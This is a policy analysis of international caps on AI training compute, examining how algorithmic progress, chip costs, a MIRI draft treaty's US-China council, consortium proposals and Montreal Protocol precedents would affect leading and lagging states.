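A cap limits arithmetic, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same arithmetic. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that MIRI relies on. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a language model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started from a formula in which a model's errors shrink as it gains weights and training text, and then asked how much extra size and text each passing year was worth. (In that formula, training compute is about six times the number of weights times the amount of text, so 10^24 FLOP would train a model with 100 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion word fragments.)

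The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). That is a little less than a threefold reduction a year, which MIRI's drafters round to three.

At that rate, the compute needed to match L's old model falls from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to the cap in about 5.7 years (log 500 / log 3). If methods improved sixfold a year, it would take about 3.5 years.

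| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed to match L's old model, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 (legal) |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^22 (legal) |
| 6 | 6.9 × 10^23 (legal) | 1.1 × 10^22 (legal) |

The uncertainty is wider than the difference between those two columns. Closing a 500-fold gap takes nine halvings, which would take between a little under four years and ten and a half years across the confidence interval that Ho and colleagues give for the halving time.

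The wait depends only on L's model and the cap, so F's own old model doesn't affect it. N, starting from nothing, could match L at the same time as F if it had equally good methods. The wait would be 3.6 years with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and 1.5 years with a cap of 10^26. When owners keep their old models, every tenfold cut in the cap prolongs L's lead by about two years. Drafters who want a wide margin of safety therefore have to accept a longer period of inequality, unless they also require owners to delete those models.

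F would also need access to the new methods. L's companies could keep theirs secret, and if F's methods were a year behind, F would match L's old model a year later. By then L could train a model within the cap that F would need three times as much compute to match.

The threefold rate may not hold under a cap either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the gains from improved methods in very small models. In models trained with about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together gave only about an eightfold gain over LSTMs, an older kind of network. At larger scales, most of the progress came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models. On this account, methods improve in rare jumps, with long stretches of minor refinement between them. F might wait far longer than six years if no jump came, or much less if one did. A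 run at the cap would be a billion times larger than those small models, so the experiment is a weak guide to progress under a cap. But it does suggest that some methods pay off only in large runs, which a cap would rule out.

### Why a ban on research freezes the gap

The progress that lets F catch up also weakens the cap. After six years, anyone who could afford a training run at the limit could train a model as good as L's best, which is 500 times larger than the cap was supposed to allow.

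Governments could keep lowering the cap, as they would be expected to under Miotti's treaty. If methods improved threefold a year, they would have to lower it to 2 × 10^21 FLOP after 5.7 years to hold ability constant. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a day and a half, and inspectors would struggle to find clusters that small. MIRI's drafters expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if methods keep improving, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

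They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By their reading of Ho and colleagues, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Governments would have time to see a cap weakening under steady progress, but might have none after a jump. A cap also would not restrain an entirely different kind of AI that needed few chips.

Restricting research, as MIRI's agreement does, is reasonable if the danger is as great as its drafters believe, but it removes F's way of catching up. With research restricted, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces much the same model in the sixth year as in the first, and L stays 500 times ahead of anything F has trained. Lowering the cap would also keep F behind unless the treaty banned possession as well.

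### How long the limit lasts

A longer cap helps F if research stays legal. After three years L would still be almost 19 times ahead, and would hold both the best model and most of the chips when the cap ended. After six years F would have caught up. Under a research ban, or a pause that holds each state at its present ability, a longer wait does not help F. MIRI's drafters expect that a halt might have to last for decades, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

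The table gives L's lead over models that F trains itself, so it leaves out open-weight models.

| Limit | What L gives up | What F and N give up | L's lead at the start | L's lead after six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^27 FLOP | Models more than twice the size of its best | Nothing they could build soon | 500 times | None, if F can pay for runs at the cap |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, larger models deleted | Its best model and all larger ones | Larger open-weight models and larger future models | None | None |
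| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, old models kept | Its next model | The chance to train a model like L's | 500 times | None if research is legal, 500 times if it isn't |
| Pause at each state's present ability | Its next model | Any better model of their own | 500 times | 500 times |

A constant lead in models can produce a growing lead in other things. Suppose L's better models add one percentage point a year to its economic growth. After five years L's economy would be about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and after thirty years about 35 percent larger. F could reduce the difference by renting L's models, but L would set the price.

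Whether F should refuse a freeze also depends on what would happen without one. If L's training runs grew fivefold a year and F's threefold, the gap would widen from 500 times to about 6,400 in five years, and F would be much better off with the freeze. If the growth rates were reversed, the gap would shrink to about 39 times, and the freeze would prevent most of F's progress. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 because it expected to lose ground in a building race. In 1996 India thought it had more to gain from further tests.

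### What a capped run costs N

Permission to train a model is of little use to a state that can't pay for it. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about 280,000 hours of H100 time. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips do half as many operations per second, so the run would take four years.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip market, shows $2.82, close to the average for completed rentals.

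| Training run | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | $7,700 | $9,900 |
| 10^24 FLOP (the low cap) | 280,000 | $770,000 | $990,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (L's model) | 140 million | $380 million | $490 million |
| 10^27 FLOP (the high cap) | 280 million | $770 million | $990 million |

These figures cover only the chips for the final run. Staff, data, experiments and failed attempts cost extra, and a company that trains at L's scale usually has long contracts or its own data centres. Even so, almost any government could pay for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The same run would have cost about $1.9 million in the second half of 2023, when the SemiAnalysis index stood at $6.62. But N can't count on prices falling further. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that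 H100 rental prices rose 35 percent between January and October 2026.

So N can still afford the training that the low cap permits. It can't have L's model, which it is forbidden to train and probably couldn't afford anyway. To compare these obstacles, suppose that better methods cut the cost of matching L's old model threefold each year, from $380 million to about $14 million after three years. A state with $14 million to spend could match that model after three years without a cap but would have to wait 5.7 years with one, a delay of 2.7 years. A state with $1 million would have to wait about 5.4 years even without a cap, so the cap would delay it by only three or four months.

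A low cap therefore burdens the states in the middle more than the poorest. The research ban, by contrast, stops training from getting cheaper, which takes away the poorest states' best hope of ever affording a model like L's.

Under the high cap, N may train a model of 10^27 FLOP, but the roughly 40,000 H100s that India's whole national programme could buy would have to run for almost ten months without interruption to finish it. N probably won't catch up, even though the cap allows it to.

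A state like N gets more for its money by using a published model than by training one. Running a model with a trillion weights takes about thirteen H100s, which cost about $310,000 a year to rent at $2.74 an hour each. This would serve only a few users at a time, but the model would be far better than any N could train under the low cap. N should probably care more about whether a treaty lets people keep open-weight models than about the exact FLOP limit.

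A state can also have permission and money but no willing seller. In November 2026 the US government said that shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries would need its permission, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Chinese companies face this obstacle most severely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes reports that Nvidia has told data centres that rent out its chips to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. According to the same article, a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China.

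Supply can run out even without a political decision. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 every type of chip rented by the hour had sold out, and customers who had chips refused to give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

A treaty could set the same cap for everyone and leave all these barriers in place. MIRI's draft would remove some of them, since it presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but not for sales of the machines that make chips. N could therefore buy computing power more easily than it could learn to produce it.

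### What FLOP leaves out

L's 500-fold lead in compute doesn't make its model 500 times as capable, because in the formula Ho and colleagues use, each increase in model size and training text removes fewer errors than the one before.

Models trained with similar compute can also differ a good deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scores vary substantially because developers refine their models in different ways after the main training. It therefore estimates how high the scores of refined models reach for a given amount of initial compute. A cap would set roughly that kind of ceiling, and each state's skill would determine how close it came. F and L could both train at exactly 10^24 FLOP and end up with quite unequal models.

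Inference, the computing a model does to answer questions, is a bigger gap in the measure. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes heavy use of inference. All the existing thresholds it reviews count only training.

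If only F used this technique, L's lead would shrink from 500 times to 5. But L can use it too, with a larger model. Long answers also take chip time, so the advantage would go to whoever had the most chips. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. A cap on training could end L's lead in old models, through deletion or better methods, and still leave L with a lead in data centres.

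*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference in any measure of a system's performance, and cites a report that inference already uses about four times as much compute as training. A limit on both would restrict L more than a limit on training does, because L would have to keep more chips idle. It would also be much harder to enforce. According to *Beyond Training*, even the most detailed defence of training thresholds leaves unsolved how to enforce limits on inference.

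Distillation from a larger model weakens the measure further, because it makes a model more capable without taking its developer over the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and danger is uncertain and keeps changing.

MIRI's drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but they settle for counting FLOP because compute is easier to measure. *Beyond Training* accepts compute thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable.

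A rough screen is good enough for choosing which new training runs to inspect or stop, since the worst result for a harmless project is a delay or a refusal. It is a weaker basis for deleting existing models, because L might have to destroy a harmless large model while F lawfully kept a small one, nearly as good, that it had distilled from L's answers.

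## Who sets, enforces and lifts the limit

A limit set in FLOP will catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, so someone has to choose the number, grant exceptions and decide when to lift the limit. MIRI's draft treaty bans the same things for every party but gives the United States and China most of the power over its rules.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body. That body tracks chips, checks training runs and proposes changes to the limits. The Council can act only if both members agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may invite other parties to attend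 and speak, but they have no vote. The Council could add members later, though MIRI describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two.

Suppose a university in Nairobi wants to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $15,000 in rented chips. It must first show the technical body all its code and data, and it may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must come to the data centre and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the draft doesn't require a reason. If Kenya's government thought a refusal unfair, it could complain to the Council, which consists of the American and Chinese governments.

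A company in California would need the same two approvals, so the rule is equal in form. But if China unreasonably refused a run, the United States could refuse Chinese runs in return. Kenya could not, because it has no inspectors in either country.

The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above the 10^24 FLOP limit. Either Council member, China or the United States, can veto an exception, including one for a medical project in India or Brazil.

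The two governments would also know more than anyone else, because the technical body has to pass on to them everything it learns, unfiltered, and other parties have no such right. The drafters suggest that American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They also suggest fitting chips with a remote switch, so that the Council could turn off any whose use it can't verify. Other parties have one role in running the treaty, which is to provide representatives who help staff the division that decides which research to restrict. Either Council member can veto the division's decisions.

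The Council can also amend the treaty, and an amendment takes effect once both members agree. Other parties may send recommendations, which the Council doesn't have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. The drafters comment that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the amendment article requires no support from outside the Council. A state that joined under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could later find itself under a cap of 10^23 without having voted on it. The NPT protects its ordinary members better, since an amendment needs a majority of all parties as well as the votes of the five nuclear powers. MIRI's draft is therefore a two-tier treaty in its governance, although its prohibitions are universal.

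### Inspection and force

Under MIRI's draft treaty, any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the inspection goes ahead only if both Council members, the United States and China, approve. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. MIRI took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. MIRI expects the two governments to watch each other through their own intelligence services, which both could probably do fairly well. Most other states would depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them.

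The penalties begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any party may act if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It must keep the action proportionate and explain it publicly, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Every party has this right, but few could bomb a data centre on another continent, and none could safely bomb one in the United States or China. The United States could also veto any Council resolution condemning an American strike.

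The same article covers states that never joined. The draft already denies them AI chips, and the drafters mention that parties could also stop them from renting chips abroad or using AI models online. To justify force, the drafters cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack in the ordinary sense, so their case depends on the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everybody. If that is true, no state can treat the risk as a purely domestic matter. Somebody would still have to judge the evidence in each case, and strong states have judged badly before. The drafters cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

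### The case for two votes

The drafters chose this arrangement mainly because they think a halt can't work without both countries. If one stayed out, its companies would go on building, so the treaty has to accommodate the interests of both. The drafters also think that the two together could persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join, and that an agreement can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve a change. The arrangement is also cheap for other states, because Council members pay the whole regular budget.

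Countries can refuse to join, so the need for their consent justifies giving each a veto over rules that bind it, but it doesn't explain why China needs a veto over a training run in Nairobi. Speed is a weak reason too, because the draft already lets the Director-General change the FLOP limits at once in an emergency, without a vote. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it for longer. After those thirty days, two rivals that must both agree could easily be slower than a larger body that decides by majority.

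The drafters would consider Council seats for other states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands has a good claim to one because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan does too, because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and the drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without joining, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would then follow rules over which it had no formal influence, even though it makes most of the world's AI chips.

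### A conference of all parties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has no privileged members. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and a state could leave on six months' notice without giving anything up. But the treaty leaves most of the hard decisions to an agency that the parties only promise to negotiate. The agency would check compliance and adjust the limits. The treaty doesn't specify who would run it, what happens if it and the yearly conference disagree, or how the conference would vote. Parties would report suspected violators to the Security Council, where five states have vetoes.

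The agency would also have a conflict of interest, because it would both enforce the cap and do research on very powerful AI. It could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that "they", which seems to mean the agency itself, can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The same organisation would then do the research, judge whether the results were safe and be in the best position to act on a favourable judgement.

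### One laboratory above the cap

The idea of such an agency comes from a paper Miotti had co-written shortly before, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). It called for a single international laboratory, the only one allowed to train models above the cap, and suggested setting that cap at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would forbid such runs everywhere else and deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best at the time, and move on to stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. It would keep its computers off the internet and be located somewhere neutral, such as Singapore.

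States that are behind have some reason to like this arrangement. No government would have the exemption for itself, unlike under the NPT, which exempts five states. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. States likely to be sidelined in a race would gain some influence over the technology. The laboratory would also let scientists study powerful systems without pressure from competitors to hurry, which gives a ban a purpose and a possible end. *Taking control* (2023) makes a similar case and promises "democratic oversight".

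It is much less clear how equal the members would be. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy and colleagues expect powerful states such as the United States and China to champion the project, and they want an early promise that every other country can join. But they propose no voting rule. They want broad participation in the ban "but narrow participation in the most advanced research", and they would vet results before sharing them, even with members. They leave aside whether governments would accept the plan, and imagine that it might grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries, in which case the founders would probably write the rules.

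In 1946 the United States proposed a similar plan for nuclear technology, under which an international authority would control all dangerous work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the talks failed. An AI consortium would raise the same question of whether the leading countries stop before or after the joint body is running. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the leading countries stop training first, though those countries' companies would presumably still have their models.

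A more basic objection to letting a joint laboratory exceed the cap is that the danger of a training run doesn't depend on who owns the computers. If the cap marks the point beyond which nobody can be confident of safety, the laboratory can't be confident either. Guards and isolated networks protect better against thieves than against a system that its makers have misunderstood. But if the cap is so low that the laboratory can safely exceed it, individual states could safely exceed it too, and will ask why they may not.

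Supporters of a joint project have to argue that the danger depends partly on haste and on the number of attempts. One careful project that stops when it sees a problem is less likely to cause a disaster than ten projects racing each other. That seems right, but a single project would only lower the risk. MIRI's drafters reject a joint project for now because nobody, including any international body, knows how to make the systems it would build safe. They list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so they disagree with Hausenloy and colleagues mostly about when to start one.

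A newer version appeared in October 2026. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint by members of a research group, proposes that states stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. It suggests that training-capable chips might still be allowed in "internationally governed scientific preserves". Whoever governed the preserves would control the only places where frontier research was still legal.

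### Who would set the pace

In 2026 AI companies and their staff began asking for something milder than a ban. In July employees of the leading companies, eventually 1,386 of them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI. They wanted the ability to slow or halt this work but didn't ask anybody to stop yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They disagreed about who should design the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies do it voluntarily before the US government steps in.

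In an essay published in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that independent safety reviewers first work inside the companies, then democratic countries set common industry standards, and global agreements come last, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The plan also includes strict limits on AI chip exports. Starting with a few countries is probably the quickest way to get any standards at all, but China and many developing countries would join the talks only after others had written the standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules also reached states that had no part in writing them.

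Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, welcomes the appeal in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* but objects to a standards body run by the companies themselves. She questions whether such a body should make decisions that affect all of humanity, and suspects that the companies want to pre-empt government regulation. Her concern is reasonable, because a leading company gains if its own safety practices become everybody's standard. But outside evaluators with real access would still find out things that governments don't know now. Governments hadn't offered much of an alternative. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported mixed reactions from policymakers, and Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

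In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that a global citizens' assembly make the decision, rather than companies or governments. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 350 members from India and China combined and about 40 from the United States. That would give people a more equal say than any of the treaties do. However, the assembly would have no inspectors or chips, and the American government would be very unlikely to let it decide when American companies may train models. It could more plausibly advise on questions that experts can't settle, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research.

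### How the limit would end

MIRI's drafters intend their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest some conditions for lifting it: a research field that has been solving problems of AI control for years, a consensus that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

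These conditions call for judgement, and none of the fifteen articles names anyone to certify that they have been met. In practice the Council would end the halt by raising the limits or amending the treaty. Either of its two members could therefore prolong the halt for every country, and together they could end it without consulting anyone else. Their interests might well conflict, because the country that expected to be ahead after a restart would be more willing to call the methods safe.

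The draft also has no rule about who may restart first. Under it, chips would stay in place during the halt, so the United States, with most of the world's AI computing capacity, could probably resume large training runs soonest. Allowing only a joint project to go first would prevent this. The Mint plan might also prevent it, because the old training chips would disappear and everybody would have to wait for new ones, though the countries with chip factories would still get theirs first.

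A state that doesn't want to wait could leave the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would remain exposed to sanctions and force after leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and no surrender of equipment. Other countries could probably enforce MIRI's rule against Kenya, but not against the United States or China. The drafters admit that North Korea left the NPT and that sanctions didn't stop its weapons programme.

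Stronger options have been proposed. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, but this would add to the power of the two governments that already have the most. New chips could instead need regular approval from several parties to keep working. Or the parties could move important data centres to third countries, which would seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. The last two options would give other states some power over the leading ones, although a government that feared for its security would be reluctant to put its best computers where others could disable or seize them.

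### Widening the say

Many middle powers want a say in the standards that will shape their societies but lack the computing power to build rival models, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). MIRI's draft could give them more influence without taking away the leaders' control over rules that bind themselves. Three changes look feasible:

- Raising or lifting the limit could require a majority of all parties as well as American and Chinese consent. Nobody needs to loosen a limit in a hurry, so this costs no useful speed. The leaders would keep their vetoes but couldn't restart by a private deal.
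- For permitted runs in other countries, American and Chinese inspectors could watch and object, while the technical body decided by a fixed deadline and published criteria. They would still see what they need to see in order to trust the result.
- A Council member under suspicion could lose its vote on whether to inspect. The United States and China both accept that rule for chemical weapons.

None of these changes gives another state a veto, which matters because the test ban treaty let any of 44 states hold it up, and it is still not in force. Involving more governments would make secrecy harder to keep, because inspectors would be reading the code and data of advanced training runs, and every extra government that saw them could learn methods that weaken the cap. The technical body could reduce this risk by giving most members its findings and keeping the code to itself.

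It is harder to tell whether the leaders would agree. They can already be outvoted on the IAEA's 35-state board and in the larger council of the chemical weapons inspectorate. But there they were mostly giving up weapons they could spare or supervising other countries' reactors. Neither government has accepted even a treaty that would give it a veto over every decision.

No voting rule would let most states enforce the treaty against the United States or China. The few states with real leverage over them are their suppliers. ASML's chipmaking machines depend on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, according to Mint, so the Dutch and German governments could stop a violator from getting new machines. A cutoff would work slowly, because a country could keep using the chips it already had for several years before they wore out. It would also have less effect as China built up its own chip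 industry.

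## The alternative of unequal duties for equal results

When countries start far apart, identical duties can leave them just as far apart. Some lawyers and diplomats conclude that a fair treaty should place heavier duties on the countries that are ahead. Environmental lawyers call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under it, every country works towards the same goal, but those that caused more of the problem, or can better afford to solve it, act sooner and pay more. The NPT also has unequal duties, but it gives the lighter ones to the strongest states.

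### The ozone treaty

The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar gases. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Rich countries had released most of these gases, while poorer ones were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers.

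Article 5 of the Protocol therefore gives a later timetable to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main gases per person a year. Americans were then using more than a kilogram each. The parties added more gases over the years, with two sets of dates for each:

| Gases | Deadline for richer countries | Deadline for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
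| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs | 2020, apart from small amounts for repairs | 2030, apart from small amounts for repairs |
| HFCs, a later substitute | 85% cut by 2036 | 80% cut by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

HFCs warm the climate but don't harm ozone, and in the 2016 Kigali Amendment the parties agreed to reduce them. For the gases that destroy ozone, both groups end at or near zero. So the Protocol, like the NPT, has two classes of states, but the difference between them has an end date.

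Later deadlines weren't enough for China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund that richer countries pay into. According to the Multilateral Fund, it started with $160 million for 1991–1993 and had $965 million for 2024–2026. It covers the extra cost of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory or training for repair technicians. For plants that make HFCs, it will also pay for lost profits, displaced workers and the dismantling of the plant (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

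A committee of seven developing and seven other countries approves the spending. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. The same rule applies when the parties tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers. The parties had always reached consensus, but the Ozone Secretariat recorded in July 2026 that a dispute over a seat on another committee might force the first vote in the Protocol's history.

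Countries have phased out around 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries. By mid-2025, the Fund's projects had eliminated about 499,000 tonnes of these substances, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, slightly more than the 489,000 tonnes planned. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets under the newer limits on HFCs, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

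The Protocol shows that states will join a ban on unequal terms if the terms favour states that are behind. The fund was not the only reason it succeeded, because a few companies made most CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### The climate convention

The UN climate convention of 1992 includes the same principle, but its members still argue about what it requires. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had to meet emissions targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against a deal of that kind, and the United States never ratified it. China had no target and became the largest emitter about ten years later. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, although developed countries still have a duty to help developing countries pay.

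A list of rich and poor countries drawn up in 1992 was soon out of date, and a similar list in an AI treaty would go out of date faster. China sits with the developing countries on the ozone fund's committee, yet it is one of the two leaders in AI. A measure such as installed chips, which inspectors could update every year, would suit an AI treaty better than a list of countries.

### What the leaders could owe

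Under an AI limit, the United States and China could take on four kinds of extra duty. They could cut first, by stopping large training runs and sealing their biggest models before other states had to act. They could pay for inspections. The chemical convention assigned this cost to states that owned chemical weapons, and MIRI's draft assigns it to its two Council members. They could share computing power, and they could share the money they make from the AI that remains legal.

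Sharing chips would be expensive but feasible. One percent of the world's AI chips, by Stanford HAI's count, is 171,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many would cost about $4.1 billion a year at the average October 2026 price, nearly as much as the ozone fund has granted since 1991. If the chips were divided equally among the 144 countries that the ozone fund has helped, each would get about 1,200. A country could use them to train a model with 10^24 FLOP of compute in ten days, or to run about ninety copies of a model with a trillion weights.

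The chips' location would matter as much as their number. If they stayed in American data centres, Washington could cut off the users. If they were spread over 144 countries, inspectors would have 144 more sites to watch. Regional centres would be a compromise, but an attack on one could also harm neighbouring countries. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, writes that strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

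A treaty could ban new models above the cap, charge owners for keeping existing ones, and share the money. A levy of 1 percent on $100 billion of sales would raise $1 billion a year, more than the ozone fund has ever received for a three-year period. Requiring the leaders to delete those models would leave less income to share, so negotiators would have to choose between removing the leaders' advantage and taxing it.

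### What the proposals contain

The drafts offer much less than this. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Article VII is a single sentence in which each party promises to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the "potential benefits" of safe AI globally. This is worth very little as compensation, because the article specifies no sum, date or payer, and Kenya makes the same promise as the United States.

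MIRI's draft treaty encourages states to join mainly by reserving the most important AI chips for its parties. That is a good reason to join, but part of the benefit is avoiding a penalty that the treaty itself creates for outsiders. A state that could buy these chips before the treaty gains no new access to them by joining.

Stauffacher, writing for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace in July 2026, has the most developed scheme. He models it on banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to national regulators. His plan has three layers:

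- Binding rules on extreme risks would apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that are also well beyond the previous best in ability.
- Below that level, countries would cooperate voluntarily on tests, incident reports and technical standards.
- Each country would decide everything else for itself, including how companies may use AI and what data they may send abroad.

The binding rules would be the same for American, Chinese and European models, and Stauffacher thinks this makes them negotiable between rivals. The help would be unequal. He argues most countries won't accept binding rules without it, so he wants one bargain that includes both. Development banks would pay for open models that any country could use, groups of countries would pool their computing power, and poorer countries would get support to adapt existing models to their own languages, farming and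 health care. He warns that poorer countries widely regard the nuclear treaty's promise to share peaceful technology as under-delivered, so help with AI must be "real, funded, and early".

His threshold is high enough that most countries would not come near it for years, so they would lose little and need little compensation. They would lose much more under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the drafts that propose one contain the vaguest promises of help.

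### Why a later deadline worked for ozone

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whoever releases it, but no single tonne matters much. Suppose rich countries release 85 units a year and poor ones 15. If the rich stop in 1996 and the poor carry on unchanged until 2010, the delay adds 210 units, about two years of the old world total, and the ozone layer recovers a little later. There is also time to correct mistakes. In 2018 scientists found that somebody was releasing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell within a couple of years, and the damage was small.

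AI training may not be like that. Suppose the leaders plan forty training runs above the cap and other states plan ten, and each run independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all fifty go ahead, the total risk is about 40 percent. If only the leaders stop, it falls to about 10 percent, so a later deadline for the others still leaves the world much safer. But if each run has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the other states' ten runs alone make one almost certain (99.9 percent), so the leaders would barely reduce the risk by stopping.

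Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog and concludes that everyone should brake. If he is right about how little we know, exempting latecomers is a bad gamble for them too.

An exemption would also attract companies from countries that don't have one. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries use their extra time only to meet their own basic needs, which made it harder for foreign companies to move production there. Training runs are easier to move than factories, since an American company could rent a data centre in an exempt country and send the finished weights home over the internet.

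### Cutting first without exempting anybody

Early cuts by the leaders need not create the danger that exemptions do, because every other state could still be bound by the cap. All states could accept the same ceiling on the day the treaty starts. The leaders could then have earlier deadlines for sealing models and idling chips, while the others could have extra time for duties that are safe to delay, such as registering small clusters. Similarly, the chemical convention did not leave other states free to make nerve agent while Russia and the United States were destroying theirs.

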